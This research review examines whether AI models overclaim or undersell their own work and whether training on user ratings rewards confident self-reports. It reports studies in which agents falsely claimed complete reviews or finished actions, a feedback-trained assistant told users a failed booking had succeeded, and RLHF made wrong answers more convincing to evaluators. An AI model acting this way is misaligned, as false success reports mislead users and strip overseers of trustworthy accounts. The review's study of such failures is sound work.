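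The study concerns general tendencies, so it does not show whether a model can evaluate a draft it has just written and can reread. It also tests whether a model can identify which subjects or situations it handles better than others, so a model that describes itself as excellent could still be better overall than one that describes itself as average. But if a description like "I am good at contract law" raises a model's ratings, most of the increase is probably contamination.

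### How often are reports of success false?

Yang and colleagues found false or unsupported claims in more than a third of the work reports they studied, even though a report after the work should be more accurate than a description before it, because the agent has a record of what it did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* describes a more controlled test. Twelve models from 2026 reviewed sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs, in which the researchers had planted one to four defects. The researchers asked each agent to say how it had scoped its review. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared in no other file.

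| Outcome | Share of 1,140 reviews | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| It skipped files and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| It skipped files and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| It skipped files and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Even if every agent that opened all the files claimed a complete review, fewer than half of such claims would be true. A user who relied on one would not have known about the higher risk of missed defects.

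Models misled users in different ways. When Grok-4.6 skipped files, it falsely claimed a complete review 9.8% of the time and didn't mention the gap 65.9% of the time. When Claude Fable 5 skipped files, it made the false claim 73.6% of the time and didn't mention the gap 1.9% of the time. The researchers chose demanding tasks because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaiming, so false claims are probably less common in everyday work.

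The admissions in the table came with the worst reviews, so a user who gives an honest but incomplete review a low rating may be judging the work correctly, even though the admission is useful. As with refusals, a low rating doesn't show whether users dislike the honesty or the missing work.

Customer-service agents make similar claims. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failures by agents that handled simulated requests, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. In 36% of them, the agent said it had completed an action when the database showed it had not. The rate was 45% for airlines and 47% for shops, but only 3% for telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the outcome independently. Agents may make fewer false claims when customers can check them, though the telecoms tasks may also have differed in other ways.

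In *AgentSWE* (2026), which asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, all nine unsupported final reports claimed that the work was complete. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. If carelessness alone had caused the false reports, some should have understated the work. One model called its web-research agent complete and validated, and said that all its citations resolved, just after a judge had scored the agent 5 on both test cases and reported that no citations matched. The numbers are small, but they suggest that users should trust an admission of failure more than a report of success.

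Developers also look for this behaviour. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models, which describe the models' testing, include scores for "false completion claims". Anthropic acknowledges in the card for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on claims from its helper agents without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work.

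### Do users notice, and do they mark the model down?

Users notice at least some false reports. Tang and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 coding sessions for cases where developers corrected or objected to an agent. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the problems Tang's team found. That figure can't show what share of false reports users catch, because a report that nobody questioned would not be in the data. Some errors become obvious only later, as when the user with the missing database tables restarted the server.

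Yang and colleagues found that after a user challenged a false report and the agent admitted it, resolving the problem took 4.3 more messages from the user on average and almost 13 minutes of the agent's time, not counting the user's reading and thinking time. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages about these problems, compared with 17.90% of messages from other sessions. Excluding the first complaint, the figure was still 30.71%.

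A developer who counts dissatisfied follow-ups, as Cursor does, would give a lower score to an agent that falsely reported success. But much of the users' annoyance may come from the failed work rather than the false report. To separate the two, researchers would need to give people the same unfinished work with a false report, an honest report or no report. The timing of the rating would also matter, because a user who gives a thumbs up right after reading "all tests pass" hasn't yet had a chance to see the work fail.

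Honest reports may also lower a model's ratings. Chen and colleagues found that people in PRISM still rated refusals and AI disclaimers lower later in the conversations, when they were comparing two answers from the same model. But a report such as "I read 40 of the 60 files" gives users more information than a refusal, and they may not penalize it in the same way.

### Are automated judges any harder to persuade?

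Developers often have another AI model judge an agent's work, and some of these judges also give higher scores to confident reports. In Advani's study, judges scored completion 0.27 to 0.36 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the record of the agent's work contained phrases such as "successfully" or "all set", whether or not the agent had succeeded. The study compared different records, which may also have differed in other ways.

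Removing the agent's closing message did not solve the problem. The judges' score for separating real successes from false ones never exceeded 0.65, even when they saw the full task specification. Guessing would score 0.5. On a second set of tasks, where agents reported success through a database entry and wrote no closing message, judges scored no higher than 0.54. They seemed to take a long series of actions as a sign of success instead.

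In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, the agent's own message had no detectable effect on the judges. They had the code itself to assess, which may make an agent's report matter less.

Yang and colleagues mention an assistant that called its own answers helpful or perfect. Its developers responded with a rule against judging its own performance. Self-praise alone has limits, even when the judge is easily fooled. In tests that Yang and colleagues cite, a fixed persuasive message with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons, so a claim of success probably helps most when it accompanies work that looks plausible.

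## When does overclaiming lower ratings, and when does modesty raise them?

Whether an overclaim raises or lowers a rating depends on how easily the user can check the work, whether they rate it before or after checking, and how far the work falls short of the claim. Whether a disappointed user comes back also matters to a company.

Much of the evidence on these conditions is about how people, such as advisers and witnesses, present themselves. The economic research covers what companies say about their products. In the main experiment on trust after confident errors, researchers chose the numbers that an AI system gave as its own confidence.

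### Can the user check before rating?

To find out when confidence backfires, researchers have to vary it independently of accuracy. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) did this in *Cheap talk and credibility*, where 184 people guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. Each participant had a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the stranger's whole body. Confident advisers named a ten-pound range and were about 95% sure of it, while unconfident ones were about 30% sure. For the first five photographs, an adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight after each photograph.

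In a second experiment with 377 people, some received free feedback on their adviser's accuracy, some received none, and the rest could buy it. Participants rated their adviser on qualities such as competence, reliability and likeability. The average ratings with free feedback, on a five-point scale, were as follows.

| Adviser | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 4.00 | 4.41 |
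| Unconfident and right | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Unconfident and wrong | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Confident and wrong | 2.23 | 2.39 |

Advisers' accuracy affected their ratings far more than their confidence did. Among advisers who were wrong, confidence lowered ratings by about 0.6 points in both experiments. Among those who were right, it raised ratings by 0.33 points in the first experiment and by a statistically insignificant 0.14 in the second.

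These figures allow a rough estimate of when a confident tone raises ratings. Suppose an adviser's overall rating is the average of these ratings, weighted by how often the adviser is right or wrong. Confidence then raises the overall rating if the adviser is right more than about 65% of the time, based on the first experiment, or 81%, based on the second. Real advisers who sound confident may be rated lower than this estimate implies, because one confident error can damage their reputation for everything else. But the estimate suggests that a very accurate model could get higher ratings by sounding certain about every answer, even from users who check them all.

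Without feedback, participants rated confident advisers higher than unconfident ones (3.54 against 3.20), whether or not the advice was right. When participants had to give up a lottery ticket to get feedback, 53% of those with an unconfident adviser did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. Similarly, participants in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment looked up hedged answers more often than unhedged ones. A confident tone can therefore make people less likely to discover errors.

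Participants who had to pay for feedback did not rate confident advisers significantly higher, but followed their advice more closely. On average, they moved 77% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 54% of the way towards an unconfident one's. Ratings may therefore understate how much a confident tone influences people.

Feedback also matters when the adviser is an AI. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss five reasoning questions with a language model that argued for whichever answer it was assigned. The researchers varied how often the model was right on the first four questions, but not its stated confidence. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the student's original answer.

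| Measure | Students who learned the right answers | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of a model that had always been right (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Reliability of a model that had always been wrong (1 to 7) | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Agreed with the always-right model on the fifth question | 95% | 90% |
| Agreed with the always-wrong model on the fifth question | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, neither difference between the two models was statistically significant. The two columns come from separate experiments, but in a third experiment that assigned feedback at random, a model's record again affected persuasion only when students learned the right answers. Students without feedback suspected that the always-wrong model made more errors, but they still followed its advice. Trust started high and fell when students saw errors, so a new model may not need to overclaim to be believed.

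Some users are satisfied because they do not recognise faults in work they can see. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), people with little experience of data visualisation made charts with ChatGPT. They rated their satisfaction 3.93 out of 5 on average, although the charts had an average of 2.4 design flaws. The study did not vary how ChatGPT described the charts, but these users would probably not have noticed an overclaim until someone pointed out the flaws.

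### What does a confident mistake cost?

A mistake can also affect whether people believe a speaker's other statements. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) asked people to judge a confident and an unconfident witness to a car accident. According to the British Psychological Society, participants at first found the confident witness more credible, but found the unconfident one more credible after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day.

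In two later experiments by MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, people chose between opposing witnesses. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom they believed, because they also considered whether a witness was well calibrated. Young children don't seem to consider calibration. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults and five- and six-year-olds all considered confidence and accuracy, but only the adults discredited people whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

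In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) used a betting game to see how long the damage lasts with an AI. A simulated system answered 60 questions and gave a percentage confidence for each answer. Participants decided whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision and then learned the truth. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

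For most questions, the system's confidence was a useful guide to whether it was right. But after the tenth question, one group saw five wrong answers in a row, each with confidence of 70% or more. That group then bet about 5 cents per question, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw no such errors. They were also less accurate at judging whether the system was right (78% compared with 89%).

The researchers then varied the number of confident errors. One error had no detectable lasting effect, three lowered bets by about 0.8 cents, and five lowered them by 1.4 cents. Seven or nine errors did not lower bets further than five did. People who had seen five errors were still betting less after the fortieth question (5.3 cents against 6.8), although by then they judged the answers almost as well as people who had seen none. Confident errors in either mathematics or trivia also lowered bets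 on the other subject, by a little over half as much.

Participants bet on their own judgement, and they could win by correctly deciding that the system was wrong. A smaller bet may therefore mean that they found its confidence harder to interpret, not that they thought worse of its answers. They also found out within seconds whether the system was right, which rarely happens when people ask for help with a tax question or a job application.

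### How large a shortfall will people tolerate?

Kopalle and Lehmann (2006), in *Setting Quality Expectations When Entering a Market*, analysed a survey in which about 200 shoppers imagined having to buy an unfamiliar brand of tyre. The shoppers estimated how many miles the tyres would last, learned the actual figure, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7. The table shows what the fitted equation implies for tyres of the same actual quality.

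| Result compared with expectation | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|
| 20,000 miles worse | −2.40 |
| 10,000 miles worse | −1.05 |
| 10,000 miles better | +0.75 |
| 20,000 miles better | +1.20 |

Doubling the shortfall more than doubled the loss, but doubling the surplus less than doubled the gain. Gneezy and Epley found a similar asymmetry in their experiments on promises.

This contrast effect is much stronger than the consumer research as a whole suggests. The shoppers had just stated their expectation in miles, which probably made the gap hard to miss, and they were only imagining they owned the tyres. But a clear measure does not guarantee contrast, since Schiebler's drugstore experiment also used one and found no effect of expectations.

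*The Effects of Advertised and Observed Quality on Expectations* (Kopalle and Lehmann, 1995) reports two computer-controlled shopping experiments in which buyers accepted bad news about a new product more readily than good news. What buyers observed also affected their expectations more than advertising did. If AI users behave the same way, they will lower their expectations quickly after discovering an overclaim but raise them slowly after hearing an overly modest description, so the effects of underselling could last longer than those of overclaiming.

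### When does exaggeration pay a company?

In their 2006 paper, Kopalle and Lehmann also model a company that is entering a market and must decide what quality to advertise. In the first period, people decide whether to try the product, based partly on the advertising. In the second, those who tried it decide whether to buy it again, and their satisfaction depends on how the product compared with their expectations. The full model has no exact solution, but Kopalle and Lehmann solve a simpler version with price and actual quality fixed.

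Write A for advertised quality and Q for actual quality. Before trying the product, people expect a quality of

E₁ = wA + (1 − w)Q

where w is the weight they give to advertising. The rest of the expectation comes from sources such as reviews, which the model treats as accurate. The chance that someone tries the product is

T₁ = a + b(E₁ − Q)

where a is the chance when expectations are accurate, and b is the effect of each extra point of expected quality. Satisfaction is

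S = s + d(Q − E₁)

where s is a baseline that does not depend on quality, and d is the strength of disappointment or pleasant surprise. After using the product, people move their expectation towards its actual quality:

E₂ = vE₁ + (1 − v)Q

A high v means that they cling to what they first believed. The chance that they buy again is

T₂ = a + b(E₂ − Q) + S

People who did not try the product in the first period have the same chance as before, T₁, of buying it in the second. The company therefore chooses A to maximise

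T₁ + m[T₁T₂ + (1 − T₁)T₁]

where m is the value of later sales relative to first-period sales. The best amount of exaggeration is

A − Q = (1/w) × [(1/m + 1 + s) / (2(d + b(1 − v))) − a/(2b)]

A negative result means that the company should understate its quality. Exaggeration pays when the part in square brackets is positive, which is the same as

b(1/m + 1 + s) > a(d + b(1 − v))

A company gains most from exaggerating when later sales matter little, when customers are easily satisfied or barely mind a shortfall, and when they are slow to change their minds. It gains less when many people would try the product anyway.

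In an invented example, a product has a quality of 6 out of 10, with a = 0.5, b = 0.1, s = 0.1, d = 0.2, v = 0.3 and w = 0.5.

| Value of later sales (m) | Best quality to advertise | Chance of a first purchase | Chance that a buyer returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 64% | 36% |
| 3 | 6.3 | 52% | 57% |
| 10 | 5.4 | 47% | 65% |

A company that depends heavily on returning customers should therefore undersell slightly, while one that cares equally about both periods should exaggerate a lot.

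The condition doesn't include w, the weight that people give to advertising, so scepticism doesn't make honesty more profitable in this version of the model. A company whose claims people discount has to exaggerate more to create the same expectation. If people in the example believed the advertising completely, the best claims would be 7.4, 6.2 and 5.7.

Kopalle and Lehmann used the tyre survey to estimate the full model. They found that if later sales were worth three times as much as first-period sales, a company should advertise 45,000 miles for tyres that last 37,500 on average. But profits hardly depended on the claim. In the cases they report, from 20,000 to 60,000 advertised miles, the highest profit was only about 3% above the lowest.

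They also compared the model's predictions with 627 American cases of deceptive advertising. In 468 of these, the company was too obscure to appear in any of five business databases. This fits the prediction that companies exaggerate more when people discount their claims, but obscure companies may also include more outright frauds. In a separate survey, 111 business students advertised about 5,200 fewer miles when the goal was long-run sales rather than first-year sales, as the model predicts. Contrary to the model, the students exaggerated more when customers relied on advertising.

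In the model, disappointment is the only reason not to exaggerate. If d is zero, the condition for exaggerating always holds, however much later sales matter. The 2025 meta-analysis by Schiebler and colleagues found that higher expectations hardly increased disappointment on average, so the model may overestimate the harm exaggeration does.

The model assumes that exaggeration lowers the satisfaction of everyone who tries the product, so exaggeration is worthwhile only if it attracts more people. A chatbot that promises an excellent cover letter has few new users to gain, because the person it is talking to has already asked for one. According to the model, then, the promise should only lower the rating. The promise could still help if it persuaded the user to read a draft they would otherwise have skipped, or if it made the draft seem better. The model leaves out this second effect, which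 is called assimilation.

### When does modesty help?

Schlenker and Leary (1982), in *Audiences' reactions to self-enhancing, self-denigrating, and accurate self-presentations*, asked participants to evaluate imaginary people who made claims about their own performance before or after it. Very positive claims made a good impression if the performance matched them or the audience never found out how it went. Accurate claims generally made the best impression, especially after the performance.

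There were two exceptions. People who had clearly excelled made a better impression by saying they had done "well" or "all right" than by saying they had done extremely well. And people who predicted that they would do badly were unpopular even when they were right. If users react to AI models in the same way, they may respond better to excellent work when the model describes it modestly, but they may like the model somewhat less if it honestly warns them before doing poor work. The modesty also has to be convincing, since participants thought "I did well, but it's no big deal" was boastful.

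When an audience has no evidence to check, mixing self-praise with self-criticism seems to work best. Robinson, Johnson and Shields, in *On the Advantages of Modesty*, found that people preferred those who described themselves in a balanced way, followed by those who only praised themselves, and then those who only criticised themselves. A model might therefore make a better impression by naming one strength and one weakness of a draft than by apologising for it. But these experiments measured opinions of a person, not of a piece of work.

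Modesty also works only if users welcome a result that is better than they expected. They did in Khadpe and colleagues' experiment, where the "toddler" travel bot received the best ratings. But Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding the Effect of Expectation Disconfirmation on Trusting Intention in Human-AI Teams* that people became less willing to trust an AI teammate both when it fell short of their expectations and when it exceeded them. People became more willing to trust a human teammate who exceeded their expectations.

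Cheng and colleagues studied people's expectations of a teammate, not the AI's claims about itself. People may want machines to be predictable, which would also explain why dating-site users in Sun and colleagues' experiment wanted to know why they had received extra matches. Predictability matters more to people when a teammate's next action affects their own work than when they are judging a finished holiday plan. Underselling might therefore raise the rating of a single result but make people less willing to rely on the system later.

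### What does underselling cost?

Underselling distorts ratings just as overclaiming does. Suppose two models write equally good letters, but one calls its letters rough attempts. Users may give that model higher scores because they are pleasantly surprised, and a developer comparing the two would then choose the model that describes its work less accurately. If assimilation is stronger, meaning that users' ratings move toward the model's own description, the modest model gets lower scores even though its letters are just as good.

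Underselling can also lead users to ignore good answers. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game, another group saw five correct answers in a row, each given with only 10% to 40% confidence. Their bets fell much less than those of people who saw confident errors, but their later earnings fell almost as much. They earned about 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 for people who saw confident errors and 5.2 for people who saw neither. Users may therefore mark a model down less for underselling than for overclaiming, even when they lose about as much from both.

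Hedges on correct answers can have a similar effect. In the puzzle game from *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, people accepted 87% of a set of correct moves when the messages had no hedge, but 49% when the model wrongly hedged them. The researchers report no statistically significant differences between these two versions, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

The harm from underselling an AI depends on how well people can choose which answers to reject. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI's advice was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and the advice had been right in about two-thirds of those. The study didn't test underselling, but if a modest description made people like these reject more advice without choosing any better, they would lose about two correct answers for every error they avoided.

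Rejecting two correct answers can be worthwhile if it prevents one serious error. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) describes community health workers who use a chatbot. A worker who rejects a correct answer can fall back on her training, supervisors and colleagues, but one who accepts a wrong answer may give a patient the wrong dose. Someone without that support has more to lose by ignoring good advice. Ratings are unlikely to reflect this loss, because a user who ignores a correct answer may never learn it was correct.

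## Does training on user feedback teach models to overclaim?

Training on user feedback probably can teach models to overclaim. Researchers have found that some raters and reward models mark down expressions of doubt, and that some models' wrong answers become more convincing after training. But no single experiment seems to have tested whether training on real users' ratings of a model's claims about itself leads it to make more of them. Nearly all the evidence concerns a model's own words, since those are what a reward model scores. The main exception is a study of shopping assistants that made claims about products.

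### How a mild preference becomes a habit

Suppose raters score each answer by its quality, q, plus a weight, w, times its expressed confidence, c:

S = q + wc

When they compare two answers, they usually pick the one with the higher score, but not always. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the standard formula for such choices, the chance that they pick the first answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is the first answer's score minus the second's. If w is 1, an answer that is 0.5 worse than its rival but 1 unit more confident has a score 0.5 higher, so raters choose it about 62% of the time. If they ignored confidence, they would choose it only 38% of the time.

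Developers fit the same formula when they train a reward model, so with enough comparisons the model recovers the raters' scores, including the weight on confidence. The raters' 62% preference for the more confident answer is mild, and they still pick the better answer in more than a third of comparisons, but the reward model scores the more confident answer higher every time.

The developer then trains the original model to earn a high reward without drifting too far from how it used to write. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the exact solution, in which the trained model's probability of giving each answer is its original probability multiplied by e^(β × reward), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A larger β means the developer pushes harder for reward. Their paper is about agreement with users' false beliefs, but the formula applies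 to any trait.

In an example with invented numbers, the original model answers a hard question correctly in 1% of its attempts. It uses confident wording in 10% of its attempts, equally often for correct and incorrect answers. A correct answer is worth 1 unit of quality and confident wording is worth 1 unit of confidence, with w equal to 1, so both earn the same bonus. The formula then gives the following results.

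| Training pressure (β) | Correct answers | Confident wording |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 7% | 45% |
| 4 | 36% | 86% |

Correct answers are rare at first, so training has few to reinforce. Confident wording is more common, so it increases faster. At the middle setting, the model sounds confident almost half the time but is right 7% of the time.

When the pressure is weak, any trait changes by roughly β times its covariance with the reward, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. In this example that gives

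change in confidence ≈ β[w Var(c) + Cov(q, c)]

change in quality ≈ β[Var(q) + w Cov(q, c)]

where Var is how much a trait varies among the original model's answers to the question. If the answers are all about equally good but differ in tone, training mostly changes the tone. If the more confident answers tend to be worse, as they were in Hosking and colleagues' data, quality can even fall. With Var(q) = 0.25, Var(c) = 1, Cov(q, c) = −0.3 and w = 1, confidence rises by 0.7β and quality drops by 0.05β. A model that already sounds certain about everything has no variation in tone, so training can't make it sound more certain.

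Training can reward confidence even if raters don't prefer it. A reward model often cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If confident answers in its training data were right more often, it can score well by using confidence as a sign of correctness, which amounts to a positive w even if the raters' w was zero. Confidence stops predicting correctness once the trained model sounds confident about everything. The same could happen with "all tests pass", which mostly accompanies good work until training starts to reward the phrase.

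The effect can also reverse. Shapira and colleagues show that the reward favors one kind of answer only if the average log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), is positive, where P is the probability that raters pick that answer. A majority of preferences isn't enough, because this average gives lopsided comparisons a lot of weight. Suppose raters pick the confident answer 60% of the time in nine comparisons, but only 1% of the time in a tenth, where its mistake is obvious. The average is slightly negative, so training would make the model less confident. Raters who catch even a few bad overclaims could therefore outweigh many who mildly prefer a confident tone.

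### What changes when the rating comes later?

What a model learns also depends on what the user knows when rating. In the earlier cover-letter example, satisfaction was P + 0.3(E − P) + 0.2(P − E), where P was the letter's quality and E the quality the user expected. A user who rates the letter before reading it properly can rely only on that expectation, so the rating is roughly E. The table shows how much a claim that raises the expectation by one point adds to the rating in each case.

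| When the user rates | Change in the rating |
|---|---|
| Before checking the work | +1.0 |
| After checking, small gap, assimilation stronger | +0.1 |
| After checking, small gap, contrast stronger (coefficients swapped) | −0.1 |
| After checking, gap too large to overlook | −0.2 |

Immediate ratings reward the claim in full, while later ratings reward it much less or penalise it. In the third row, the model would do best by underselling.

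In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how the timing of training ratings affects AI shopping assistants. The assistant could see the features and prices of three products, and the shopper had to ask about them. A large language model played the shopper and supplied the ratings for training. One assistant trained on ratings the simulated shopper gave at the end of the chat, and the other on ratings it gave after learning how the purchase had turned out. The researchers then had 200 people use the two assistants.

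| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution. The first assistant falsely claimed that two of the products had it, while the second admitted that none did. A developer who looked only at the ratings given straight after the chat would have seen no meaningful difference between the two assistants.

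These claims were about products, so the study shows how the timing of feedback affects honesty in general, not self-presentation. But a user is in much the same position as these buyers when a model says it has fixed a bug. The study also gives no sign that later ratings teach underselling, since people's satisfaction with the second assistant hardly changed once they knew the outcome. The study wasn't a strong test of this, because buyers learned only whether the product met their requirement, which left little room for a pleasant surprise.

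Some companies already use later signals. Cursor, for example, rewards edits that persist in the code, although a buggy edit can also persist until someone notices the bug.

### Does the model have to intend to deceive?

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses training with raters who see only part of the model's work. Such training favours whatever looks best to the rater. The paper proves that if this differs from the best behaviour, the trained model must show at least one of two faults. In "deceptive inflation", it earns approval by making the rater overestimate its work more than the best model would. In "overjustification", it does worse work to avoid looking worse than it is. Both definitions depend only on the rater's errors and the quality of the work, not on what the model wants or knows.

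Their example is an assistant that installs software while the user sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages, and it has an incentive to do so if the user takes a log without errors as a good sign. A sufficiently suspicious user removes that incentive but can create another, which is to fill the log with details the user would rather not read to prove that the job was done.

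The proof assumes that what the rater sees depends only on what happened, so it does not cover a model that falsely tells the user the installation worked. Lang and colleagues mention this case but do not analyze it. Such false claims seem likely to make the problem worse, since a false sentence is easier to produce than a misleading log.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users who wanted to book a trip. The users couldn't see that the booking tool had failed, and they tended to give negative feedback if the assistant mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant told users that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to talk them out of the trip, or asked for more details as if nothing had gone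 wrong.

The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false reports of success, but the assistant steered more users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change in the project's models, even the most harmful ones.

This is the most direct evidence that feedback can teach a model to report success falsely. The evidence is weaker because the users were simulated and gave their thumbs up before discovering that they had no ticket. A real traveller would find out eventually, but by then the thumbs up would probably already be in the training data.

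### Do reward models favour confident answers?

Reward models provide the strongest evidence for the mechanism, because researchers can change an answer's stated confidence and nothing else. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to answers from a standard test set that has a better and a worse answer to each question. They included an instruction explaining the 0-to-10 scale.

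When two copies of an answer differed only in their stated confidence score, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with a score between 7 and 10 over the one with a score between 0 and 3. They did this for the worse answers as well as the better ones, for which favouring confidence would be reasonable. When the researchers gave the worse answer a high score and the better answer a low one, the reward models chose the worse answer far more often than they did without scores.

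They also compared models' stated confidence on common-sense questions before and after RLHF. The scores varied before RLHF and were mostly high afterward. In their own training runs, ordinary RLHF generally made models more accurate but worse calibrated.

Few real answers give their confidence as a number, so results on ordinary wording matter more. *Relying on the Unreliable* reports an average reward of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements with strengthening phrases, and −1.86 for hedged statements. The human choices in the training data were similarly biased against hedges but showed no preference for emphatic certainty. Models trained with RLHF used more strengthening phrases than hedges, whereas the base and instruction-tuned versions used more hedges.

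*One Bias After Another* (2026) confirms that reward models penalise hedging. Every reward model tested significantly favoured a direct wrong answer over a hedged wrong answer. When the correct answer contained a hedge, the models' accuracy at choosing it fell by 22.6% on average.

The results of the two 2024 papers fit a penalty for doubt better than a bonus for boasting. Emphatic wording did not help an answer. A high confidence score did, but a score of 2 out of 10 expresses doubt, so the difference could come from a penalty on low scores. Training on such rewards should therefore mainly remove hedges. In the cover-letter example, a model would stop calling its draft "a rough attempt" before it started calling it "excellent". None of these experiments tested promises or self-praise, so it is unknown whether reward models favour them.

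### Does training make wrong answers more convincing?

A biased reward model matters only if training on it changes how people judge the results. The best test of this is still *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which found that human approval rose much more than correctness. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program, for which they could write and run their own tests. They earned more for correct judgements.

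| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate before and after | Increase in wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on votes from a public comparison site | 40.8% to 48.2% | 23.5 points |
| Questions, reward model trained on unhurried judgements | 42.9% to 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% to 45.7% | 18.3 points |

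The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong answers to the same questions. Evaluators also became more confident in their wrong judgements.

After training, the question-answering model defended wrong answers with invented or selective evidence and with arguments that were internally consistent but false. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes people look for, and its faulty programs could still pass the evaluators' own tests. This is overclaiming in a broad sense, because the models' output looked better than it was. The researchers did not measure whether the models also expressed more certainty.

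Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and 45 people did the judging. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current models. The 2026 audits of coding agents found frequent overclaiming in far more capable models, but because they examined finished models, they can't show which part of the training caused it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports that RLHF made models more indifferent to the truth, but its support is not fully independent because its RLHF results come from models that Liang and colleagues had trained.

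### What happens in live products?

Companies publish little about what happens when they train models on user ratings. The most detailed account is by Han and colleagues, who studied heart reactions in Meta's chatbot. Their study measured tone rather than overclaiming, but it shows how training on real feedback can change how often a model uses a phrase that people like.

Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart in the training data, mainly because people used hearts to close a conversation. The researchers trained two versions of the chatbot with different weights on hearts and compared them with a version that gave hearts no weight.

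| Version | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight on hearts | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate weight | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| High weight | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores come from another reward model that Meta trained on expert annotators' choices. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the first version, so they tended to end conversations. A goodbye was a sign that a conversation had gone well, but training rewarded it as if it had made the conversation go well. Training could make reports of success more common in the same way, since they also tend to come at the end of work that pleased the user.

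The heart predictor also gave low scores to some correct refusals, because users rarely react warmly to a refusal. The researchers tried filtering these cases out of the data with little success, and relied on a separate safety score to compensate. An honest "I couldn't finish this" might also score low for the same reason.

Meta could still have missed a rise in overclaiming, because its test compared the number of hearts, and an overclaim that users believe would increase that number. The predictor's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts that ten earlier versions of the chatbot received, so it predicted users' reactions very well, but that is not evidence that it tracked whether the chatbot's statements were true. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is the best-known case of training on live feedback, but the company's account of it concerns sycophancy.

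### Two experiments from 2026

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) reports that training for approval had a much weaker effect on a model's calibration than the title suggests. Sahoo trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward of +1 for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the question, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging. The model also received up to +0.5 for using words that express certainty. It then answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions.

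The trained model's average calibration error was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the original model, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). Sahoo acknowledges this and uses "collapse" to mean the state the trend points towards. The original model may have been hard to shift, since it corrected the planted answer in two of the three cases Sahoo looked at before training.

Even a large effect would have been weak evidence about user feedback. No users or raters took part, and the experiment rewarded confident words directly, so it could not show that people's ratings reward them. Sahoo also measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the four options, which readers never see, rather than from the words the experiment had rewarded. DeVilling illustrates why this difference matters with a model that is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35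 right. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but if it states every answer without hedging, it will mislead its readers 15 times.

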